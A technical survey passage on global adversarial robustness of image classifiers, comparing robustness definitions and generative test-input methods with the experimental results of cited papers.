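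### A straight line between two classes

Call the two inputs a and b. Divide the straight line between them into N equal steps, which gives the points

zᵢ = a + (i/N)(b − a) for i = 0, 1, …, N

and choose N large enough that each step is at most ε long. The first point is a and the last is b, so the prediction must change somewhere on the way. Take the first point whose predicted class differs from that of a, and the point just before it. These two inputs are at most ε apart and get different predictions, so they form a global pair.

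If a shows a 7 and b shows a 3, the points between them look like double exposures in which the 7 fades out as the 3 fades in. Ω contains these mixtures, as the proof requires, because mixing two images with brightness values between 0 and 1 always gives another such image. The proof assumes only that the network predicts two different classes, so it covers a perfect classifier and a network hardened by any kind of adversarial training.

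Under the l∞ norm, no two images are more than 1 apart, so ten steps are always enough on MNIST with ε = 0.1, and 200 steps on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.005. Repeated halving is faster. The network classifies the midpoint between a and b, and its predicted class can't match both ends. At least one half of the line therefore still has different predictions at its ends, and the search repeats on that half. The distance shrinks from 1 to 0.0625 after four evaluations, which is close enough for MNIST, and to 0.0039 after eight, which is close enough for CIFAR-10. By comparison, G-PGD computes 60 gradients in every round.

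Halving also works where gradients fail. In the steepest one-input classifier (k = 200), a gradient search that starts at 0.6 never moves, because the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Halving from 0.6 and −0.4 tests 0.1, −0.15, −0.025 and 0.0375, and ends with the global pair −0.025 and 0.0375. It ends with the same pair when k is 2 or 15, because the three classifiers agree on the class of every input. They differ only in the pair loss, which is 0.72 for k = 2, 0.90 for k = 15 and 5.0 for k = 200 when the class at 0.0375 is the label.

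An attack rate near 100% is therefore no evidence of a defect. Hu and colleagues did not test this baseline, which would have scored 100% on all their networks. To improve on it, a global attack has to find pairs with a higher loss or pairs close to inputs that matter.

### What the proof means for claims of robustness

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) state as a proposition that no classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one predicted class is globally robust, however small ε is. In a longer version of the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this using the same straight line. They also conclude that the line contains a point with both predictions arbitrarily close to it, so the classifier isn't even locally robust there, for any ε.

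Their example has a single input feature and five training points. The values 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 to class 1. A linear classifier trained with a standard software package gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is 0.0054 from this boundary. Testing only the training points would therefore suggest that the classifier is robust for any ε below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it isn't robust for any ε.

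Izza and Marques-Silva then searched for pairs in five published networks with Marabou, a verifier. A verifier is a program that either proves a property for all inputs in a region, produces a counterexample, or reports that it couldn't decide. They gave Marabou two copies of each network and asked for two inputs at most ε apart with different predictions. On a laptop, with a limit of one hour per search, the times were as follows:

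| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTaxiNet | 0.07 s | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.90 s | 0.90 s | 1.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 42.5 s | 28.7 s | 50.6 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | Timed out | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Timed out | – | – |

The two timeouts are not evidence in favour of the convolutional networks, because the proof guarantees that both have global pairs. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, repeatedly halving the segment between two images from different predicted classes would find a pair in four evaluations.

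Pairs at ε = 0.001 exist only if the network accepts brightness values between grey levels. Two different stored images normally differ by at least one grey level (1/255 ≈ 0.0039), so every classifier passes automatically at any smaller ε. The proof works again when ε is at least one grey level, because any stored image can turn into any other in at most 255 steps that change no pixel by more than one level. For discrete inputs, Izza and Marques-Silva likewise require ε to be at least one step, and they report finding pairs in all their experiments with binarised networks.

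The proof fails if Ω has gaps wider than ε. For example, a loan application may contain a yes-or-no field, which has no values in between. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) describes two earlier methods for verifying fairness that rely on such fields. These methods compare only inputs that agree in every categorical field, and treat any change of class between two such neighbours as a violation. A network can then pass only if its decisions never depend on the continuous inputs alone, which rules out image classifiers.

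Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much broader conclusion about existing research, that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". They argue that test inputs drawn at random from existing datasets, as in the annual verifier competition VNN-COMP, miss the fragile points that must exist. Their conclusion is correct if the declaration is about the whole classifier, but a verifier's result for one image is only about inputs near that image. In the five-point example, the prediction is constant within 0.005 of 0.7, even though there is a fragile point at 0.6946.

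The paper's argument against *certified robustness* has a similar weakness. The definition it criticizes requires a guarantee, at any input, that the prediction is constant within some set around that input. The set can be smaller for inputs nearer the boundary. At 0.65, which is 0.0446 from the boundary, a radius of 0.04 is small enough. The definition does fail, but only at one point on the line, the boundary itself, where no such set exists. The paper's wording has also become milder. The 2023 version calls certification efforts "necessarily futile", while the 2025 version says they can be ineffective.

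Robustness on all of Ω may be more than anyone needs, so a tester could restrict the inputs to those that might occur in use. Izza and Marques-Silva object to using an inferred distribution for this. A distribution inferred from a tiny sample may be wrong, and it makes other inputs unlikely without excluding them, so any guarantee is only probabilistic. They also know of no clear way to build such a distribution into an automated reasoner. They consider explicit rules that forbid certain inputs more promising, but leave them to future work.

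Restricting the inputs removes the objection only if the permitted set contains no gradual path between the classes. A robust classifier is possible if the set contains clear digits but none of the double exposures between them. But the proof still applies if the set contains any gradual series of images from a 3 to an 8, even if that series isn't a straight line. Other researchers restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce, and such a set may contain many such series.

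### Limiting how much the outputs change

Even when Ω has no gaps, a useful classifier can be globally robust under a weaker definition. Several such definitions exist, and they differ in which pairs near the decision boundary they allow. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports no agreement on which is right.

The oldest of the definitions discussed here doesn't mention classes at all. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network globally robust if no output changes by more than a fixed amount β between any two inputs at most ε apart:

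if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then |pₖ(x₁) − pₖ(x₂)| ≤ β for every output k

In the one-input classifiers, the probability of class 1 changes most between −0.05 and 0.05. It rises by 5 percentage points for k = 2, by 36 for k = 15 and by more than 99.9 for k = 200. With β = 0.1, only the classifier with k = 2 passes.

This definition suits networks that output a quantity such as a steering angle. Izza and Marques-Silva object that it means little for classifiers, because a tiny change in the outputs can still change the class, such as a move from 50.5% to 49.5% when there are two classes. A large change can also leave the class unchanged. If the confidence in a digit falls from 99% to 70%, the network fails at β = 0.1 although it gives the same answer.

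Hu and colleagues propose judging a network by its largest pair loss. With a threshold of 1, the classifier with k = 2 passes because its largest loss is 0.80, and the other two fail. The existence proof therefore undermines the attack rate, which counts every pair equally, but not this proposal.

### Requiring confidence before a pair counts

Athavale and colleagues (2024) keep the comparison of classes but ignore pairs at which the network is unsure. For a confidence threshold τ, their definition requires that for all inputs x and y in Ω:

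if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above τ, then f(x) = f(y)

Either input can be x, so a pair with different predictions is a violation if the network is confident about at least one of them. The idea is that a good network should have low confidence near its decision boundary. If a network passes this one-sided test, its users are guaranteed that any prediction with confidence above τ will stay the same under every change of at most ε, even for an untested image.

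Two years later, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argued that the one-sided test is often too strict and may fail networks that seem secure. They proposed a two-sided test:

if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and the confidence is above τ at both x and y, then f(x) = f(y)

In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer cat with 60% confidence. The one-sided test counts this as a failure. But if the surrounding system rejects every answer below 80% confidence, nobody will act on the wrong answer. The system would accept it only if the network were at least 80% confident in the cat.

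The one-input classifiers show how much the two tests differ. Let τ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1. The confidence reaches 75% at a distance of ln 3/k from the boundary. A classifier passes the one-sided test if this distance is at least 0.1, because no confident input then has a neighbour across the boundary. It passes the two-sided test if the distance is at least 0.05, because the two confident regions are then at least 0.1 apart.

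| Steepness k | Distance at which confidence reaches 75% | One-sided test | Two-sided test | Lowest τ that passes the one-sided test | Lowest τ that passes the two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.549 | Pass | Pass | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 15 | 0.073 | Fail | Pass | 81.8% | 67.9% |
| 200 | 0.005 | Fail | Fail | Over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

With k = 15, the inputs −0.08 and 0.01 violate the one-sided definition. The classifier predicts class 0 with 77% confidence at −0.08 and class 1 with 54% at 0.01. With k = 200, the inputs −0.05 and 0.05 violate both definitions.

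Athavale, Teuber and colleagues prove that any network that passes the one-sided test also passes the two-sided test at the same threshold or a higher one. They show that the reverse is false with a classifier equivalent to the one-input classifier with k = 1, and a perturbation limit of ε = 1.5. Only the product of k and ε matters, so this is a rescaled version of the k = 15 case in the table.

The last two columns of the table give more information than a pass-or-fail result at a single threshold. Athavale and colleagues (2024) show that a verifier combined with a binary search can estimate the lowest threshold at which a network passes the one-sided test. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* searches, for each class, for the smallest class confidence at which the network is globally robust. It also has a targeted version, which forbids only changes to one particular class.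 For example, a designer could let the network confuse a stop sign with a no-entry sign but not with a speed limit sign.

Both tests allow some undesirable behaviour. Under the two-sided test, an attacker may still turn a confident correct answer into an uncertain one. This is harmless if a person checks the uncertain cases and has time for them. In a system that must decide immediately, making the answer uncertain may be enough for the attacker's purpose.

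A developer can also make a classifier pass either test without changing any prediction. Dividing every score by 20 before softmax turns the classifier with k = 200 into one with k = 10, which passes both tests at τ = 0.75. The boundary and every global pair stay the same, but confidence is now below 75% at all inputs within 0.11 of the boundary. A network that is never more than 75% confident passes both tests automatically. Any report of a pass must therefore include the share of ordinary inputs that the network classifies with confidence above the threshold.

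If the true boundary lies at 0, the classifier with k = 200 gives the right answer everywhere but still fails both tests. Whether this is a fault depends on what ε stands for. If ε is a sensor's error, a true value of 0.05 can produce a reading of −0.05, so a confidence above 99.99% in class 0 is unjustified. If the inputs are exact, that confidence is justified.

### A high loss without two confident predictions

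The 2019 experiments report attack rates and losses but no confidences. An average loss of 10 doesn't prove that the classifier gave two confident and contradictory answers, because a pair can have a high loss without them.

For example, in the classifier with k = 200, the pair with the largest loss has one input almost on the boundary. This pair does not violate the two-sided definition, but other pairs in the same classifier do.

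A classifier can fail the one-sided test, with a largest loss near 20, and still pass the two-sided test because it has no violating pair. This happens when the steepness is 200 to the left of zero and 2 to the right. At −0.1 the classifier is almost certain of class 0, while just to the right of zero it predicts class 1 with slightly over 50% confidence, so the pair loss is close to 20, as before. But its confidence in class 1 doesn't reach 75% until 0.549, which is far more than 0.1 from any input in class 0.

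With more than two classes, a high loss doesn't guarantee confidence at either input. The following three pairs would all have a loss of 4.77, G-PGD's average on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Prediction at x₁ | Probability of "ship" at x₁ | Prediction at x₂ | Verdict at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, 98% | 0.85% | Ship, 97% | Violates both definitions |
| Frog, 90% | 0.85% | Ship, 40% | Violates only the one-sided definition |
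| Frog, 35% | 0.85% | Ship, 30% | Violates neither |

The published tables therefore can't show how many of the pairs violate either definition. The attack rates of 95% or more can't show this either, because they would include pairs of all three types.

Anyone who still had the saved pairs could settle the question by running the network once on each input. A new attack could also look for violations directly, by maximising the smaller of the losses in the two directions instead of the loss in just one. If the confidence is above 75% at both inputs of a global pair, the network gives the other input's class a probability below 25% at each, so both losses are above ln 4 ≈ 1.39. For k = 200, the best pair would then be −0.05 and 0.05, with a loss of 10 in each direction. For the lopsided classifier, the smaller loss can't exceed 0.80, so its harmless pair would no longer look severe. With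 more than two classes, a loss above 1.39 in both directions wouldn't prove a violation, so the program would still have to check the confidences at the end.

### Declining to answer near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output, written ⊥, that lets the network abstain. It defines a network as globally robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, the network either predicts the same class for both or abstains on at least one. Walking from a 7 to a 3 then no longer produces a forbidden pair, because the walk has to cross a strip of inputs between the two classes on which the network abstains.

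The network can create this strip by answering only where its original prediction is constant within ε/2. Suppose it answers at both x₁ and x₂, which are at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the original prediction there must match the answers at both points, and the two answers must be the same. This argument applies to any classifier, not just neural networks. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which is about classifiers built from decision trees, points out that any classifier becomes globally robust if it abstains wherever it has not been shown to be stable.

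With ε = 0.1, each of the one-input classifiers would abstain between −0.05 and 0.05. Steepness doesn't matter under this definition, so even the classifier with k = 200 is globally robust. The scores can change suddenly as long as the network abstains near the change. Rescaling the scores also has no effect, unlike in the confidence tests.

The strip can cover almost all of an image space, even though it looks narrow on a line. For example, a two-class linear classifier for 784-pixel images could have weights that are all the same size m, half positive and half negative, and a boundary that passes through uniform grey. A random static image would typically score about 8m from the boundary, but changing every pixel by 0.05 can shift the score by 0.05 × 784 × m ≈ 39m. The classifier would therefore have to abstain on all but about one in a million static images. It could still answer for real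 images if their scores were much further from the boundary.

Abstaining on static doesn't make the network less useful, and Leino and colleagues would ideally have it abstain only on inputs unlike real data. But a network that always abstains also meets the definition, so they also measure the share of labelled test images that the network classifies correctly without abstaining, and train it to raise that share. Checking that the network is still useful therefore requires human labels, even though the guarantee about nearby inputs doesn't.

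### Averages over a dataset

Some researchers use "global" for a summary of local results. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines global robustness as the average *maximum safe radius* over a finite test set. An input's maximum safe radius is the largest distance within which the network's prediction never changes. A network can score well despite having pairs at its boundary, because the score depends only on how far the test images are from the boundary.

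They measure distance by the number of pixels that differ, which they consider a good model for attacks such as a sticker on a road sign. The existence proof works for this distance too. Take two images that the classifier puts in different classes, and replace the pixels of one with those of the other, one at a time. The prediction must change at some point, so every useful classifier has two images that differ in a single pixel and get different classes. Calculating the exact average is NP-hard, so their program computes an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap for as long as it runs.

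An average can hide fragile inputs. In the five-point example of Izza and Marques-Silva, the training points lie 0.695, 0.395, 0.295, 0.005 and 0.305 from the boundary. The average is 0.34, but one of the points changes class after a shift of less than 0.006. Ruan and colleagues use an average, although they write that their measure aims to capture the worst case in a set of inputs. Their definition compares predictions with each other and not with labels, so an image that the network misclassifies consistently counts as robust. Izza and Marques-Silva also object more fundamentally to any definition that covers a finite set of points, because nobody would need machine learning to classify inputs that were known in advance.

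A *robustness curve* gives, for every ε, the share of labelled inputs that have a misclassified input within ε, so it shows the individual distances that an average hides. In the five-point example, the curve jumps to 20% at 0.005, stays there until 0.295, and reaches 100% at 0.695. "Global" here means covering all distances, not all of Ω, since the curve does not describe inputs unlike the test data.

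Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why a single ε can mislead. They compared five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the share of test images for which PGD found a misclassified input:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
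| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a limit of 1/255, but at 8/255 it is the worst of the four methods meant to improve robustness. A paper that reported results for only one of these limits could recommend or reject it, depending on which limit it used. Of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues reviewed, 12 gave results for a single limit. The 2019 tables on global attacks also use only one limit, ε, for each dataset.

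On MNIST and on pictures of clothing, the curves of two networks became steeper at roughly the ε used in training. Risse and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the networks overfitted to that ε, because training pushed the boundary only just beyond that distance.

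## Keeping the search among meaningful inputs

Confidence thresholds and abstention remove many harmless pairs from the count, but they still apply to all of Ω, which is almost entirely noise. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, criticise the attacks of Hu and colleagues for this reason. They argue that a search starting from random noise will almost certainly produce pairs with no meaningful true class, and that a search starting from a known image isn't really unrestricted. The point about known images is too strong, because 100 rounds of G-PGD can move far enough to turn any image into any other. The point about noise is harder to answer, because Hu and colleagues didn't count how many of their final pairs are recognisable.

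### When a disagreement on static matters

Some testers have good reason to search among meaningless inputs. A network has no built-in check for invalid inputs like the one a square-root function can use to reject a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and returns an animal. They add that altered pixels rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions, so tests of this kind are more relevant to security than to everyday reliability. An attacker who can set pixel values directly can produce inputs outside the distribution of natural images, and so can a broken sensor. If a car's failing camera sends slightly different static in every frame, a global pair among those static images means the steering decision can flip from one frame to the next.

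In most such cases, however, a single image is enough to show the fault. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) mentions "fooling images", which are noise or patterns that a network confidently puts in a known class. The network should reject them, and the "meaningless" class of Hu and colleagues was meant for this. A tester who wants to know how often users will get a wrong answer needs a search limited to images people can recognize.

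### A program that writes characters

Li and colleagues replace Ω with a probability distribution D over inputs. They want D to concentrate on images people would recognise, avoid the true borders between classes, and take little computation to sample. Sampling uniformly from Ω produces static. The regions the network assigns to each class aren't suitable either, because they can extend across the true borders.

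Their solution is a *probabilistic program*, a series of random choices in which later choices depend on earlier ones. A program for handwriting might choose the number of strokes in a letter, then the shape of each stroke, then its position, and then draw the letter. An expert decides what the choices are and how they depend on one another. Training then adjusts the probabilities of the choices to make a set of labelled examples as likely as possible. The program takes the class as an argument, so each new image comes with an intended label.

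In their experiments, Li and colleagues used an existing program that imitates human handwriting in 50 classes, modelled on the Omniglot collection of characters. They scaled its output to 28 by 28 pixels and tested DCN4, one of the most accurate published networks for that collection.

### Three ways to count a failure

Let f(x) be the predicted class, c(x) the true class, and x′ any input within ε of x. Li and colleagues compare three conditions that a robust network could have to meet:

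- m₀: f(x′) = c(x′). The prediction is correct at every nearby input, so the tester needs a label for each of them.
- m₁: f(x′) = c(x). Every nearby prediction matches the true class of x, so one label is enough. Local attacks use this condition.
- m₂: f(x′) = f(x). The prediction doesn't change. This needs no labels, and an input that violates it belongs to a global pair.

To see how they differ, suppose the one-input classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0, the true boundary is at x = 0.3, and ε = 0.1.

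| Input x | Predicted class | True class | m₀ | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The *robustness risk* is the probability that an input drawn from D has at least one x′ within ε that violates the chosen condition. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the risk is 25% under m₀, 20% under m₁ and 10% under m₂.

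Li and colleagues break these figures into parts. The *classification risk* is the ordinary error rate, here 15%, from the inputs between 0 and 0.3. The *boundary risk* is the share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the network's boundary, here the 5% between −0.1 and 0. The risk under m₁ is the sum of these two. The risk under m₀ also includes the *ground truth boundary risk*, from correctly classified inputs near the true boundary but not the network's, here the 5% between 0.3 and 0.4. In general, the sum for m₀ is only approximate because the two neighbourhoods can overlap. The risk under m₂ can't exceed the risk under m₁, and here it is half as large because it leaves out most of the consistent errors.

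The best possible risk under m₂ is zero, but a useful network can reach it only if D leaves a gap around the network's decision boundary. Li and colleagues assume that an ideal program leaves such a gap. A real program with continuous random choices will occasionally draw a character halfway between two classes, so a gradual path between the classes still exists. This path matters less for m₂ than for definitions that forbid every pair, because characters the program almost never draws add almost nothing to the risk.

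### Counting neighbours instead of looking for the worst

Networks in use rarely meet even this standard, so Li and colleagues relax it. They draw random inputs within ε of x and measure the share that violates the condition, which they call the *local robustness risk*. The input x passes if this risk is at most a threshold t. The *cumulative robustness curve* R(t) is the share of inputs from D that pass at threshold t. The test at t = 0 is essentially the strict one, and the curve rises as t grows.

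The relaxation is larger than the tiny values of t suggest. For a linear score over 784 pixels, with weights of equal size and ε = 0.1, random changes mostly cancel, so the shift in the score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the weight size. An attack that moves every pixel in the worst direction shifts the score by 78.4 times the weight size, or 48 standard deviations. An input passes at t = 10⁻¹⁵ if the predicted class leads by eight standard deviations, but an attacker could overturn a lead six times as large. Li and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that adding noise to a network can protect it when violations are rare enough. Without this added noise, a high R(t) is weak evidence that a network can resist deliberate attacks.

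### Estimating a probability of one in a billion

Small values of t are also hard to test by sampling. If one neighbour in a billion violates the condition, a tester who draws 100,000 neighbours will almost certainly find no violations. Li and colleagues therefore measure how close each neighbour comes to a violation. The *margin* at x′ is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the reference class, which under m₂ is the class predicted at x. A neighbour violates the condition if its margin is above zero.

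For small perturbations, the change in the margin is roughly a sum of many small contributions, one per pixel, so the margins should approximately follow a normal distribution. If they have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the local robustness risk is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −μ/σ. With μ = −6 and σ = 1, this is about one in a billion. Estimating μ and σ takes only 200 random neighbours, but the tail of the true distribution may differ from that of the normal distribution.

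*Adaptive multilevel splitting* avoids this assumption by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones:

1. Draw 200 random neighbours of x and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that only the top tenth exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the 20 survivors until there are 200 again, then move each copy by ten small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
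4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If half the neighbours have a margin above zero after nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.5, or one in two billion. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 15 rounds and 30,000 runs of the network. The random steps use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as GEVMCMC does. But here the target stays fixed within each round, which gives the sampling a sound theoretical basis that GEVMCMC lacks.

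Even 30,000 runs are too many to repeat for every input. The full method, ACE, therefore applies splitting to only a few inputs and computes the normal estimate, which takes little compute, for every input. It then fits a straight line relating the logarithms of the two estimates and uses it to correct the normal estimates for the remaining inputs.

Li and colleagues compared the methods under m₂ on a desktop computer, repeating each experiment 30 times. The table gives the average share of characters that pass, with the standard deviation in brackets:

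| Method | Characters per run | Of these, with splitting | Time | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 25 | 0 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | – | – |
| Splitting only | 70 | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 s | 95.2% (2.4) | 86.7% (4.4) | 74.0% (6.7) |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

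At the smallest threshold, about a quarter of the characters fail. Each of these has a neighbour within ε that the network puts in another class, so this figure is a lower bound on the share of characters with such a neighbour. The paper doesn't state the value of ε used for this table, so the figures are hard to compare with other results.

ACE's estimates vary much less than those from splitting alone in the same running time. Li and colleagues treat all the methods as unbiased, so they take a smaller standard deviation as a sign of greater accuracy. But at t = 10⁻¹⁵, the larger ACE run averages 2.9 points below splitting alone, nearly three times the uncertainty in that difference after 30 repeats. The straight-line correction may therefore introduce a slight bias for the rarest violations. Li and colleagues report that the normal approximation works better for smaller perturbations.

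The "certification" is statistical. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees with 95% confidence that the share measured on 800 characters is within 4.8 percentage points of the true share, provided every local estimate is exact. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 characters.

The splitting procedure also produces counterexamples, since the neighbours that cross zero are misclassified characters. Li and colleagues show a selection of these characters for several values of ε and describe them as varied and understandable to people. They neither asked other people to read the characters nor retrained the network on them. The method depends on having a good program for the inputs. One exists for handwriting, but a comparable program for photographs would be much harder to write.

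### Searching a generator for errors

For photographs, researchers usually learn the generator from data. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the *latent vector*, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A class-conditional GAN also takes a label, so a user can specify the class of image, such as the digit 7.

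Song and colleagues search such a generator for *unrestricted adversarial examples*, which are images that people can classify and the network gets wrong, however far they are from any known image. The search starts with the latent vector z at a random point z⁰ and adjusts z to minimise a loss with three terms. The first term is low when the network under attack predicts a chosen wrong class. The second keeps z near z⁰, so that different starts give different images. The third is low when an auxiliary classifier, trained together with the GAN, still predicts the intended class. This classifier replaces the human label during the search, much as the other networks do in DeepXplore.

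The substitute isn't reliable enough to be the final judge, so Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority answer. They attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences, which prove for most test digits that no change within ε = 0.1 can cause an error. For each network, they generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% and 88.8% of the images overall, but for 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to be a 1. About half of the apparent errors on 1s were images that people didn't read as a 1 either. The proofs remain valid because they cover only small changes to known digits.

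Selecting images that the classifier appears to get wrong makes this problem worse. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 10 of 1,000 images, and a classifier reads those 10 correctly but misreads another 10. The classifier then disagrees with the intended label on 20 images, and half of these disagreements come from the generator's mistakes, although it draws the right digit 99% of the time.

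Dunn and colleagues train a GAN normally, then continue the training with an extra reward for images that the target network misclassifies. Rewarding errors from the start worked badly, because changes that made an image more misleading usually made it less realistic. Even in the later stage, they apply the extra reward in only one training step out of ten. They tested the method on one of the certified networks that Song and colleagues had attacked. Crowd workers confirmed the intended digit for 80% of the misclassified images, compared with 66% without the extra training.

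The continued training also helps against a defence. When Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on the generated images, the classifier learned to resist the fixed generator of Song and colleagues. But Dunn and colleagues' generator could adapt to the new classifier, and was still finding new errors after 30 rounds. On ImageNet, the adapted generator fooled a network more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. However, image quality fell considerably, and the crowd workers had judged only digits, so it isn't clear how many of the ImageNet images still showed the intended object.

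### Pairs on either side of a behaviour change

The searches by Song, Dunn and their colleagues return single images, each of which needs a label. DeepJanus, introduced by Riccio and Tonella (2020) in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, is closer to a global attack because it returns pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the *frontier of behaviours*. Every useful classifier has such pairs, so they ask where the pairs lie. A good digit classifier should misread a 5 only once it has become unrecognisable or looks like a 6, while a poor one misreads clear 5s.

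DeepJanus represents a digit by smooth curves instead of pixels. It traces an MNIST image to obtain the curves, moves the points that control their shape, and converts the result back into pixels. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters a population of pairs and keeps the best. It favours pairs whose members are close to each other and to the frontier, and pairs that differ from those already found, so that the results spread along the frontier. DeepJanus sets no fixed per-pixel limit on the difference between the members of a pair, and its search begins with a labelled digit.

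The same method works for a simulated self-driving car, using the bends of a road instead of the strokes of a digit. Nearly all the roads on the frontier of a well-trained steering network violated American highway design guidelines, while many of those for a poorly trained network were valid. In the digit experiment, 20 crowd workers judged the images, and the better classifier again had fewer valid inputs on its frontier. These results distinguish good networks from bad ones, which the attack rates of 95% or more in the 2019 experiments couldn't do.

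Later tools replace the hand-made curves with a learned generator. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) builds on Mimicry, a tool by Weißl and colleagues. The program generates an image of one class and blends in the latent vector of a rival class. It finds the smallest amount of blending that changes the prediction by repeated halving, then keeps the pair only if the two images are similar enough. This is the same halving search as in the existence proof, but along a path of generated images instead of double exposures.

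They also pull the latent vectors towards their average, which makes the images more typical but less varied. People checked 25 pairs for each setting. Without this adjustment, the people checking accepted 11 pairs on MNIST, 23 on pictures of clothing and 13 on CIFAR-10. With the latent vectors at 60% of their original distance from the average, the people checking accepted 20, 24 and 17. With so few pairs, small differences mean little.

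Other recent tools use *diffusion models*, which learn to generate an image by removing noise step by step. *NatADiff* (2025) guides these steps towards the boundary with a chosen wrong class. It computes the classifier's gradient on altered copies of the image, which weakens pixel patterns that only a network would react to. The image instead gains visible features of the wrong class. These could also change what people see, so the true class needs checking. In the paper's tests, the method slightly lowered overall image quality but produced images closer to known natural photographs that fool classifiers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to each test case, so a tester can control the content without first collecting a special dataset. The paper reports more informative failures than earlier generative methods across several vision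 tasks.

### Do people recognise the images?

Riccio and Tonella (2022) count an input as valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the listed classes. A valid image may no longer belong to its original class. If a generator starts with a 5 and produces a clear 6, labeling it 6 is correct, but the test tool records an error.

In the study, 220 crowd workers classified images from five tools. Each tool had altered its images until the network's prediction changed. The study also covered ImageNet photographs of pizza, but the table shows only the digits, which all started as a 5. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded images on which they disagreed about validity. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

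| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: still a 5, if valid | SVHN: valid | SVHN: still a 5, if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

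A learned generator keeps images within the set of digits, but it can change which digit an image shows. Sinvad's generated house numbers look convincing, but only about one valid image in eleven still shows the original digit. On MNIST, small pixel changes preserved the original digit best.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared GANs and diffusion models with *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), which compress images into latent vectors and reconstruct them. The same evolutionary search altered the latent vectors in each case, and 364 people took part in the checks. The table shows how many of the reported errors they confirmed, meaning that both assessors found the image valid and it still showed the intended class. These are the results for the larger of two step sizes:

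| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

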